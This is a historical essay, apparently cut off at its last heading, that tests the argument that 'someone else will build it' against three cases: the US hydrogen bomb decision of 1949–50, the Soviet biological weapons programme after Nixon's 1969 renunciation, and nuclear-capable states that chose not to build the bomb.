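The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, and within weeks some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb, which the Americans then called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, which releases energy. The main fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, was fairly cheap, and designers expected to make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more of it. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had worked on the idea since 1942, but no one knew how to make it work.

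This time the president's advisers argued frankly but in secret about whether it would make any difference if the United States held back.

### The advisers' report of October 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether it should begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and none of the eight members present endorsed the effort. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but objected that a single bomb could devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would mean killing enormous numbers of civilians.

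They weren't against nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material, for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and for research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient.

The members disagreed about whether the United States should refrain from building the weapon regardless of what the Soviet Union did. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed an annex that said, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." They hoped that the American example would help to limit war. They answered the inevitability argument by accepting that the Soviets might build the weapon anyway but denying that the United States would lose much if they did. American work would not deter the Soviets, they wrote, and it was "by no means certain" that the Soviets would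 succeed within a decade. If the Soviets did use a super bomb, retaliating with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as retaliating with a super bomb.

The six added that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon". In 1949 no physicist could be sure that a hydrogen bomb would work, and a successful American test would settle the question for everyone.

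Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, signed a separate annex. They called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was conditional. They proposed that the president say it was wrong to start such a programme and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought that even without inspectors the United States could very probably detect another country's test, and that it could retaliate with atomic bombs if anyone used a hydrogen bomb. They had good reason to expect detection, since American monitoring had picked up the first Soviet atomic test only weeks earlier.

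### The case for building it

Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, had already asked his colleagues on 5 October for an effort on the scale of the wartime project. Teller and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence lobbied for it in Washington, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, supported them. Herbert York, who later directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, summarised their reasoning in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). They thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build the bomb, so forgoing it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They saw no moral difference between developing this weapon and any other.

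Strauss's premises in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (25 November 1949) were that the weapon was probably feasible, that the Soviets were technically capable of making it, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to be dissuaded. Two days earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had told the defence secretary that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon while the United States did not, and that an American decision not to develop it would not prevent its development elsewhere. These statements did not address how soon a rival would succeed if the Americans held back.

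The commissioners divided three to two against building. David Lilienthal, their chairman, sent Truman both positions. In the memorandum enclosed with *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949), all five agreed that the Soviets could probably develop the bomb about as fast as the Americans could, and that the United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test. Henry Smyth, whose published history of the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviets, voted against building and pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

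The two in the minority, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control before going ahead, even though Strauss was one of the bomb's main sponsors. But they had in mind controls on all weapons of mass destruction, and the Soviets had already rejected the American plan for controlling atomic energy.

### "Can the Russians do it?"

Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what followed in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they thought American restraint might lead to Soviet restraint. Bundy says neither ever gave solid reasons for this hope. The committee took its recommendation to Truman on 31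 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said, "In that case, we have no choice."

That day Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announced only that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one. In March he secretly ordered an all-out programme. By then the public knew that Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviets, and the news strengthened support for the bomb.

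Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. He apparently didn't ask whether they had started, how long they would need, or whether they might stop if the United States did. They had started, so he was right to treat them as a rival, whereas Roosevelt's scientists had been wrong to treat Germany as one after 1942.

### Five countries test the bomb

When Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb, nobody knew how to design one. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history written in 1952 by Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theoretical work at Los Alamos. Within months of Truman's decision, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that Teller's design would need vast amounts of tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen, to ignite its deuterium fuel. The reactors that made a kilogram of tritium could instead have made about seventy kilograms of plutonium,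 enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Even if the deuterium ignited, the reaction would probably die out.

In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way round the problem. They would put an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy case and use its radiation to compress a separate capsule of fusion fuel, which burns far better when it is dense. This two-stage design is the basis of modern hydrogen bombs.

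| State | First atomic test | First successful two-stage test | Yield (megatons of TNT) | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | More than 10 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 1.6 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 1.8 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 3.3 | 2 years 8 months |
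| France | February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 2.6 | 8 years 6 months |

Britain had tried a two-stage device in May 1957, but it yielded only about 0.3 megatons. The French knew throughout their programme that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but still took more than three times as long as the Chinese to develop one after their first atomic bomb. Knowing that something can be done evidently still leaves a lot of work to do. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that he could not explain how the Chinese had been so fast.

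The table leaves out the Soviet test of 12 August 1953, which many Americans took for a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, give its yield as 400 kilotons, about twenty times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Its designers called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry, because it wrapped layers of uranium and fusion fuel around a core. Ordinary high explosives could not compress the whole mass enough for much fusion, so about 80 percent of the energy came from fission. The Sloika was a usable weapon, and the Soviets hoped to build a version of several megatons, but by mid-1954 they could see that a deliverable version would struggle to exceed half a megaton to one megaton without large amounts of tritium.

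How far the Soviets lagged depends on which tests one compares. The Sloika came nine months after the first American test, Mike, and Strauss took the short interval as proof that Truman had decided just in time. The first Soviet two-stage bomb came three years after Mike. But no aircraft could have dropped Mike, an 80-ton apparatus with refrigeration equipment. The United States first tested a two-stage design suited to an aircraft in March 1954, with a yield of 15 megatons, less than two years before the Soviet two-stage bomb.

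### What the Soviets would have done

Soviet work on fusion weapons began long before Truman's decision. German Goncharov's history (American Institute of Physics, 1996) describes a report on the energy of light elements that Yakov Zeldovich presented to a government technical council on 17 December 1945. In June 1948 the government assigned the physicist Igor Tamm to help Zeldovich study a hydrogen bomb, and Tamm brought in several students, including Andrei Sakharov, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. By 1949 the group had documented the layered design and the choice of lithium deuteride, a solid fuel that needs no refrigeration. American research may have encouraged the programme before Truman's announcement, since Fuchs had told the Soviets the state of that research as of 1946.

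Sakharov became the best-known designer of the Soviet bomb and later a dissident. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have seen an American halt as a trick or as stupidity or weakness, and would have carried on to avoid the trap or to profit from the mistake.

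Sakharov's testimony is the best available against Oppenheimer and Conant, and he had no reason to flatter Stalin or defend the arms race. But he was a junior physicist in 1950, and he was judging his rulers' character rather than reporting a decision he had seen them make. His judgement supports premise 1, that someone else would have built the bomb. It doesn't show how long they would have taken without an American test to follow, and Stalin died in March 1953, before even the Sloika was ready.

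#### The dispute over fallout

Soviet scientists may have learned more from Mike than that a hydrogen bomb was possible. When fusion fuel burns at very high density, it floods the surrounding uranium with neutrons and creates unusual heavy isotopes, which drift away in the fallout. A skilled chemist who measured them could infer that the designers had compressed the fuel far more than ordinary explosives could. Bethe called this the "key to the whole business". He thought the three years from Mike to the Soviet bomb was about how long the Soviets would have needed to analyse the debris and build their own, but admitted he could not prove it.

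His evidence was stronger in the British case. By his account, British scientists told him in 1960 that they had learned about compression from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had given them for a second opinion.

Soviet records give the fallout theory little support. Wellerstein and Geist trace the Soviet two-stage design to a memo of January 1954, in which Zeldovich and Sakharov sketched a box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a Sloika at the other. Their own work could plausibly have led them to the idea, since they needed something stronger than high explosives to compress the Sloika's layers. Even after developing the design, Soviet scientists did not know whether American bombs used the same principle. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after Mike to test for traces of it, but a chemist mistakenly poured the concentrated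 sample down the drain.

Bethe was confident partly because he believed Teller and Ulam had reached their design through a series of accidents that the Soviets were unlikely to repeat. If the Soviets reached the same idea through the Sloika, it depended less on accident than he thought.

The Soviets may also have received a leak much earlier. In 1946, Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had filed a patent at Los Alamos for a design that used radiation to compress fuel. De Geer (2018) reports in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, said he collected this material from Fuchs in London in March 1948. If so, the Soviets had an important idea for nearly six years before they used it. Wellerstein and Geist judge that the spies' information on hydrogen bombs was of limited value, and the long delay is consistent with that.

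I think the fallout theory is probably wrong for the Soviet Union. It is harder to rule out that Mike mattered simply because it showed that a hydrogen bomb was feasible.

### York's estimate of the cost of waiting

York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored the American example. He assumed the United States would still have improved its fission bombs, as the committee wanted. In November 1952 it did test a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb, more powerful than the Sloika. When the Sloika exploded in August 1953, the Americans would have detected it, recognised that it was partly thermonuclear, and started their own crash programme.

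York estimated that this later programme would have conducted a Mike-like test between September 1955 and April 1956. The later date is based on the pace of the real programme. The earlier one allows for better computers, the results of the booster research, and wider political support than Truman's programme had in 1950.

In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their two-stage bomb in 1955, within months of the first American test of such a bomb. He argued that this gap would have mattered little, because going from a prototype to a large stock of weapons usually takes several years and the United States had the greater capacity to produce them. In the case he thought most likely, the Soviets would have tested only in 1957 or 1958, well after the Americans, because they would have lacked the stimulus of the Mike test.

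The later Soviet evidence weakens York's most likely case, since the Soviets seem to have found the design largely by themselves. But his worst case already assumes they keep to their actual schedule, so his conclusion about American security does not depend on the fallout theory. Bethe's point about accidents is a stronger objection to that conclusion, because if Teller and Ulam were lucky in 1951, York can't assume the Americans would have been equally lucky in 1955.

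York's dates also provide a test of premise 2, that a rival would build the bomb about as soon. Even in his worst case, nobody would have tested a two-stage bomb before September 1955, nearly three years after Mike. York thought a delay might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He put the chance that they would stop the weapon at much less than even, but thought that chance was worth a small risk.

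### The ban that nobody proposed to Truman

Bundy found York's technical case persuasive but thought it was politically impossible to renounce the bomb unilaterally. A president who had done so and then had to announce an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage. Bundy concluded that Truman decided correctly on the choice put to him, but objected that nobody gave Truman another choice.

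The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country test a thermonuclear weapon. The ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet territory, because each side could watch for the other's tests from outside. Theoretical work could have continued, but no calculation could establish that a design worked, so neither side could have relied on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested. Fermi and Rabi had supplied the essential parts of this plan.

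Their plan differed from the majority's in the incentive it gave Moscow. If the United States renounced the Super unconditionally, the Soviets could build one without changing what the Americans did. Under a mutual pledge, a Soviet test would release the Americans from their promise, so the Soviets would have a reason not to build the weapon. Air sampling would detect a test, so the Americans would have had to trust the Soviets only between samples.

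A ban would have been hard to define. A rule against any fusion would have banned the booster tests that the advisers favoured, but the Soviets might still have been able to test the Sloika if the rule covered only the largest explosions. Violations would probably have been easier to detect. In 1953 American scientists worked out from fallout that the Sloika involved substantial fusion, and they could speculate about how its designers had arranged the materials.

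Nobody developed the idea, for several reasons. Fermi and Rabi did not press it, and secrecy kept it from people who might have. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all worked on the American control plan of 1946 and seen the Soviets reject it. Oppenheimer warned George Kennan, the State Department's planning chief, that any less binding plan would cause too much dissent for the government to approve it in time. The day after Truman's announcement, Senator Arthur Vandenberg suggested offering to suspend the project once the Soviets accepted adequate international control. Truman had no comment, according to a press conference transcript from the Truman Library (1950).

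In 1952 the wartime research chief Vannevar Bush urged Acheson to postpone the Mike test and seek an agreement on testing first. He later argued that a ban would have been "self-policing", since each side would know at once if the other broke it. Acheson would not try to stop a programme with so much support.

Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban, and Sakharov's account suggests that Stalin would have suspected a trick. But the American failure to propose a ban in January 1950 is harder to defend than the decision to build the bomb. The Americans had no thermonuclear device to test until the spring of 1951, so they could have negotiated for over a year without slowing their own work.

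### Answers to the case questions

In 1950 only the United States and the Soviet Union could hope to build a hydrogen bomb within several years. Britain did not test an atomic bomb until 1952, and France and China tested their first ones later.

Both the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to build a hydrogen bomb. The Soviets had a small but serious theoretical programme when Truman made his decision. His advisers had correctly inferred that the Soviets were working on the bomb, but they did not know it for certain.

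The follower gap was three years between the first American and Soviet two-stage tests, and less than two years between their designs suited to aircraft. Britain followed the Soviet Union by two years. York's dates suggest that if the United States alone had held back, the first two-stage bomb would have come about three years later, and that the United States might well have been the one to test it, in response to the Soviet Sloika.

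The American hydrogen bomb program did not cause the Soviets to start theirs, and the evidence that the first American test made them faster is weak. Britain is a better example of a country that built the bomb in response to others. Its government decided to build one in 1954, after both larger powers had tested thermonuclear devices, and its scientists apparently learned from debris from Soviet tests.

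By 1968, all five states that had tested an atomic bomb had gone on to test a hydrogen bomb. France and China had not signed the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests, and both tested their hydrogen bombs in the atmosphere. Some advisers opposed building the bomb, but their government overruled them.

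## Biological weapons after the United States stopped in 1969

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, which had spent 25 years developing ways to use disease against people, animals and crops. He asked Moscow for nothing in return, although the Russians could certainly build such weapons. Nineteen years earlier, Truman had ordered the hydrogen bomb after hearing that the Russians could build one. About two years after Nixon's announcement, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme.

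Premise 1 of the inevitability argument, that someone else will build the technology, was therefore true. The open question is whether the United States lost anything by not building it too.

### Why Nixon stopped

Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of the chemical and biological programmes in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of them. The Vietnam War had fuelled this criticism, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, also received studies from a former Harvard colleague, the biologist Matthew Meselson, which argued that biological weapons were risky and of little use.

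National Security Council staff set out the options that October. They described biological weapons as hard to control, unpredictable and slow to take effect. They thought a reply in kind to a biological attack would come too late and probably achieve no military purpose, and that the weapons would add little to nuclear ones in an all-out war with the Soviet Union. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility", and that agents meant only to incapacitate would help mainly in a first strike on an unprepared enemy that could not escalate. They expected any offensive capability to be politically damaging, and every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping one.

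The staff also noted that the weapons were relatively cheap and that virtually any industrial nation could make them. They did not say so, but this gives a country with a large nuclear arsenal a selfish reason not to develop them. Few states can afford nuclear weapons, and a superpower that perfects a cheap alternative does some of the development work for other countries. Some of the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had similarly objected to showing that it could be built.

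Nixon also saw a political opportunity. Lee DuBridge, his science adviser, urged him to publicise any renunciation widely to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". The day after announcing the renunciation, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme when it had just reached fruition, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme. His advisers mainly doubted that a president would ever have a good use for the weapons.

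But Nixon's orders, recorded in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation while promising not to use them first. His advisers saw a possible use for these weapons but thought the biological weapons he gave up were nearly useless, so the decision is weak evidence that governments will sacrifice a real military advantage. It is much better evidence on whether a country has to match whatever its rival builds.

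Nixon's advisers recommended giving up American biological weapons even though they did not rule out a Soviet threat. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, prepared a briefing on Soviet chemical and biological warfare for the National Security Council's meeting on 18 November, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The staff had already warned that intelligence on biological weapons was very limited, and they called Soviet use of the weapons alongside nuclear ones a credible but tenuous threat.

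### A treaty without inspectors

In August 1969 Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty banning them. Earlier negotiators had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Milton Leitenberg, a University of Maryland researcher, wrote the main history of the Soviet programme with the biologist Raymond Zilinskas and summarised it for a congressional hearing. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) says that the Soviets opposed the British proposal at first but changed their position in 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the Americans.

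Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. But American and Soviet negotiators dropped two provisions of the British draft, one banning research and the other allowing inspectors to visit sites. A research ban would have constrained the United States as well, because Nixon's orders allowed work on "offensive aspects" of biological agents where needed to plan defences.

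The convention was a common rule, like the hydrogen bomb test ban that nobody proposed to Truman, but compliance was harder to check. Outsiders can detect a bomb test from a distance, but they cannot detect a biological weapons laboratory that way unless something goes wrong, and they can easily mistake it for a vaccine or drug laboratory. The convention had no inspectors, although it needed them more than a test ban would have.

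Diplomats later negotiated a protocol that would have added monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention, but in July 2001 the Bush administration refused to sign it. The administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and it worried about exposing American defensive research and companies' confidential information.

### The Soviet expansion

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion of the offensive programme. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet government was doing essentially the opposite of what Nixon had done, and that new biotechnologies drove the programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation.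 According to CISSM, Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat managed a secret programme, code-named Ferment, to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

The *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the Soviet programme's total staff at 65,000 and describes the programme as the longest and largest of its kind. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were ready to start mass production within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* judges that the programme's capabilities far exceeded those of any other known.

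Despite its size, the programme posed little direct threat to most of the United States. Leitenberg found that its delivery systems could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, and found no evidence for reports of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. The likely targets were Europe, the NATO forces there, and China.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed people living nearby. Wampler calls this the deadliest accident in any Cold War biological weapons programme. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention had been in force for four years, but it gave other governments no right to send inspectors to Sverdlovsk. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, other governments learned the full scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

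The first of these defectors, the director of a major Soviet laboratory, reached Britain in October 1989. The following March, Britain and the United States asked the Soviet government to close the programme, and over the next year and a half their leaders and officials raised the issue as many as fifteen times. Politburo papers prove that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed.

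Boris Yeltsin, who took over in January 1992, publicly admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that the programme had continued until March 1992. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but Leitenberg writes that he did neither. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American officials visit its military biological facilities, but talks on implementing the agreement collapsed in 1996. Western aid programmes gained access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites and helped convert them to civilian work. Three defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether the programme fully ended.

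### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

Some Soviet officials apparently believed that Nixon's renunciation was a fraud, and the American government had given them reason to. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The CIA and the National Security Council did not learn of this until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, an article on the deception, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

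The messages ended only months before the Central Committee approved the expansion, so they could have influenced it. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they argue that it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, and that this belief gave impetus to the Soviet programme. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their view that the Soviets increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

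Two years later Leitenberg was more definite. After interviewing former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme, he concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. This is compatible with the book's suggestion about anthrax, because a false report could have persuaded officials to make more of one weapon even if they had already decided to break it.

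The evidence on either side is thin. There is no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers that Leitenberg could consult, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they can't show what leaders thought in 1971. Former officials had an incentive to say they had believed the Americans were cheating, because it made their own cheating look defensive. Soviet intelligence never identified any place in the United States where the supposed secret programme could have been operating.

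Wampler lists other grounds for Soviet suspicion. In 1964 a retired general who had headed the American programme claimed that a biological attack on the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. American defensive research left room for offensive work. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins against Nixon's orders. This discovery may help explain why the suspicion lasted, but the Soviets had approved the expansion of their own programme four years earlier.

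The Soviet programme's age is better evidence that fear of the Americans did not cause it. It began in 1928. Leitenberg points out that no other country had such a programme then, and that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy. In 1971 Soviet leaders were expanding a programme that had run for over forty years, at a time when biology seemed to offer new kinds of weapon. The belief that the Americans were cheating probably helped the programme's supporters win money and overcome doubts, but it is much less likely that the Soviets would have stopped if they had known the Americans were not cheating.

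Inspections would have helped with both problems. Soviet inspectors could have visited the converted American facilities, and American inspectors could have tried to find out what Biopreparat was doing.

### What stopping cost the United States

The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons during the Cold War. That alone is little evidence for or against Nixon's decision, because the Soviets were preparing for a major war that never came. The decision should be judged by whether keeping biological weapons would have made the United States safer in such a war, or made one less likely.

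Keeping biological weapons probably would not have protected the United States from the Soviet programme. The country kept its nuclear weapons, and American officials had judged in 1969 that responding to a biological attack with biological weapons would be slow and largely pointless. A large stockpile also would not have immunised American soldiers against Soviet weapons.

The possibility of a secret attack is harder to dismiss. The staff had admitted that the United States might not detect a covert biological attack or identify the attacker, and a nuclear threat deters poorly if nobody knows whom to retaliate against. But biological weapons would not have helped identify the attacker either, and the staff thought public health measures and perhaps better warning devices were about all the government could offer.

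The United States may have lost some knowledge by stopping. People who design weapons learn what an enemy could do, and American defensive researchers may have fallen behind while the Soviets, but not the Americans, were applying genetic engineering to weapons. Nixon's orders limited this loss by allowing research into offensive methods for defensive purposes. It probably mattered more that American intelligence failed for nearly two decades to discover the scale of the Soviet programme.

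Stopping had benefits too. The convention gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for demanding that Gorbachev and Yeltsin close the Soviet programme, and they could hardly have pressed those demands while running a similar programme themselves. Leitenberg also observes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical reports that the Soviets apparently copied. If the Americans had continued, they might well have given the Soviets more to copy.

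"Someone else will build it" was true of biological weapons, but it did not follow that the United States had to build them too. That conclusion also requires that having the weapon protects a country from a rival who has it, or gives the country some other advantage that justifies building it. Biological weapons gave a state with thousands of nuclear weapons very little protection or advantage. A state without a nuclear deterrent might reasonably have decided differently. A nuclear deterrent does not guarantee restraint, though, since the Soviet Union had one and still expanded its biological weapons programme.

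### The five questions

**Who could build the technology?** In 1969, the staff judged that almost any industrial nation could make biological agents. Far fewer states could run a programme on the Soviet scale, with dozens of sites and tens of thousands of employees.

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. The United States worked on them from the Second World War until 1969, and Britain had stopped before it proposed the Biological Weapons Convention.

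**How long was the follower gap?** The follower gap doesn't apply here because both powers already had weapons. After the Americans destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972, the Soviet Union was the only one of the two with an offensive programme for about twenty years. It gained no known military or diplomatic advantage from this.

**Did the first builder induce the rest?** The Soviet programme was older than the American one, so the United States did not induce it. The Soviets did get ideas from American research, and American deception may have led them to make more of at least one weapon. The American decision to stop in 1969 did not lead the Soviets to stop.

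The United States ended its biological weapons programme because its government saw little military value in the weapons and a political benefit in giving them up. The Soviet leaders signed a treaty to stop but continued their programme. Defections, Western pressure and the end of the Soviet Union eventually closed or converted most of it, but Russia has never let outsiders confirm what became of the military part.

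## States that could have built nuclear weapons and did not

On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which as many as 25 nations had the weapons (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

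By 1975 there were six or seven nuclear-armed states. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and India had exploded a device in 1974, while Israel had probably built weapons without testing them. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

Kennedy gave his warning while defending the test ban talks, and said that the spread would happen "unless we are successful". A few months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all except underground tests, so his condition was partly met. The Pentagon had made a more cautious forecast that February. *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021) reports that the Pentagon expected eight new nuclear states, for a total of twelve, and thought that cost, lack of military need, legal limits and moral pressure might deter others. The number of nuclear states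 has never reached twelve.

### How many states tried

The number of states that tried to build nuclear weapons depends on what counts as trying. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, gives a figure of 31 to 38 programmes, including some that states only considered. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts seventeen "dedicated" projects, in which the top leadership had clearly committed itself to producing a bomb. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. So between a quarter and a third of the states that at least considered a bomb built one, compared with ten of the seventeen that committed themselves.

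Researchers disagree even about individual countries. A widely used dataset, as described by PNNL, an American government laboratory, classifies states as not interested, exploring, pursuing or acquiring. The line between the first two is vague, because a government can ask its physicists for a study without wanting a weapon. Jo and Gartzke, who compiled another dataset, record no programme in Egypt, for example, because it never obtained the large reactors it would have needed to make plutonium. But Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that Gamal Abdel Nasser did start one in the 1960s, and gave it little money partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival.

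The date at which a state acquires the bomb is also disputed. According to Hymans, American intelligence agencies changed their standard for North Korea. In the 1980s they asked whether it would develop and test a weapon, but by the early 1990s they asserted that it had weapons because it had allegedly accumulated enough bomb material. North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006, so the two standards give dates more than a decade apart.

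Some states tried to build nuclear weapons and failed, which is different from holding back. In Hymans's count, all seven dedicated projects launched before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten launched since then had succeeded by 2013, after about seventeen years, and the outcome of one other, Iran's, was still open. He blames political leaders who overruled their scientists, as in Iraq, which spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. Poverty does not explain the pattern, since the states that failed had higher average incomes at the start than those that succeeded.

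### Does being able to build lead to building?

Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, asked whether a country that becomes technically able to make nuclear weapons must eventually make them, which is close to a direct test of the inevitability argument. He statistically modeled which countries became nuclear powers and when, and found that political and military motives accounted for their decisions. The evidence contradicted the idea of a "technological imperative", in which capability alone drives proliferation.

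Such a test requires deciding which states were capable of building nuclear weapons. Meyer used ten indicators, including uranium deposits, electricity supply and the production of steel and nitric acid. He could not observe whether a country had suitable engineers, so he treated three years of running a research reactor as evidence of nuclear expertise, and a car industry as evidence of skill with explosives and electronics. By this measure, 34 states were capable in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the list and found 48 in 1992, but he assumed, without saying so, that any country could buy uranium.

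Sagan argues that these lists of capable states are far too long because they don't account for the hardest step, making highly enriched uranium or plutonium. They can also underestimate a state's capability. Stoll's method classed North Korea as incapable in 1992, and a later version of the index ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea five years before the North Korean test. Many of the listed states could not have built nuclear weapons, so counting them as having refrained makes restraint look more common than it was.

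*Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, has a better list, which Sagan reproduces. The list sorts states without nuclear weapons by their access to bomb material.

| Estimated time to a first bomb | States in 1977 | Those that have had nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa, Sweden, Taiwan, West Germany | South Africa |
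| Four years | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Mexico, Norway, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland | Israel, Pakistan |
| Six years or more | All others | North Korea |

Half a century ago, 23 states were thought to be within four years of a bomb, not counting Israel, which probably already had weapons. Only two of the 23 have built one since, and eight of the nine closest never did. The estimates were rough, and probably too short because they assumed that each state would be as competent as the United States and have a government united behind the project. But even if the true times were three times as long, nearly all of these states have had time to build one.

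### The treaty and the later statistics

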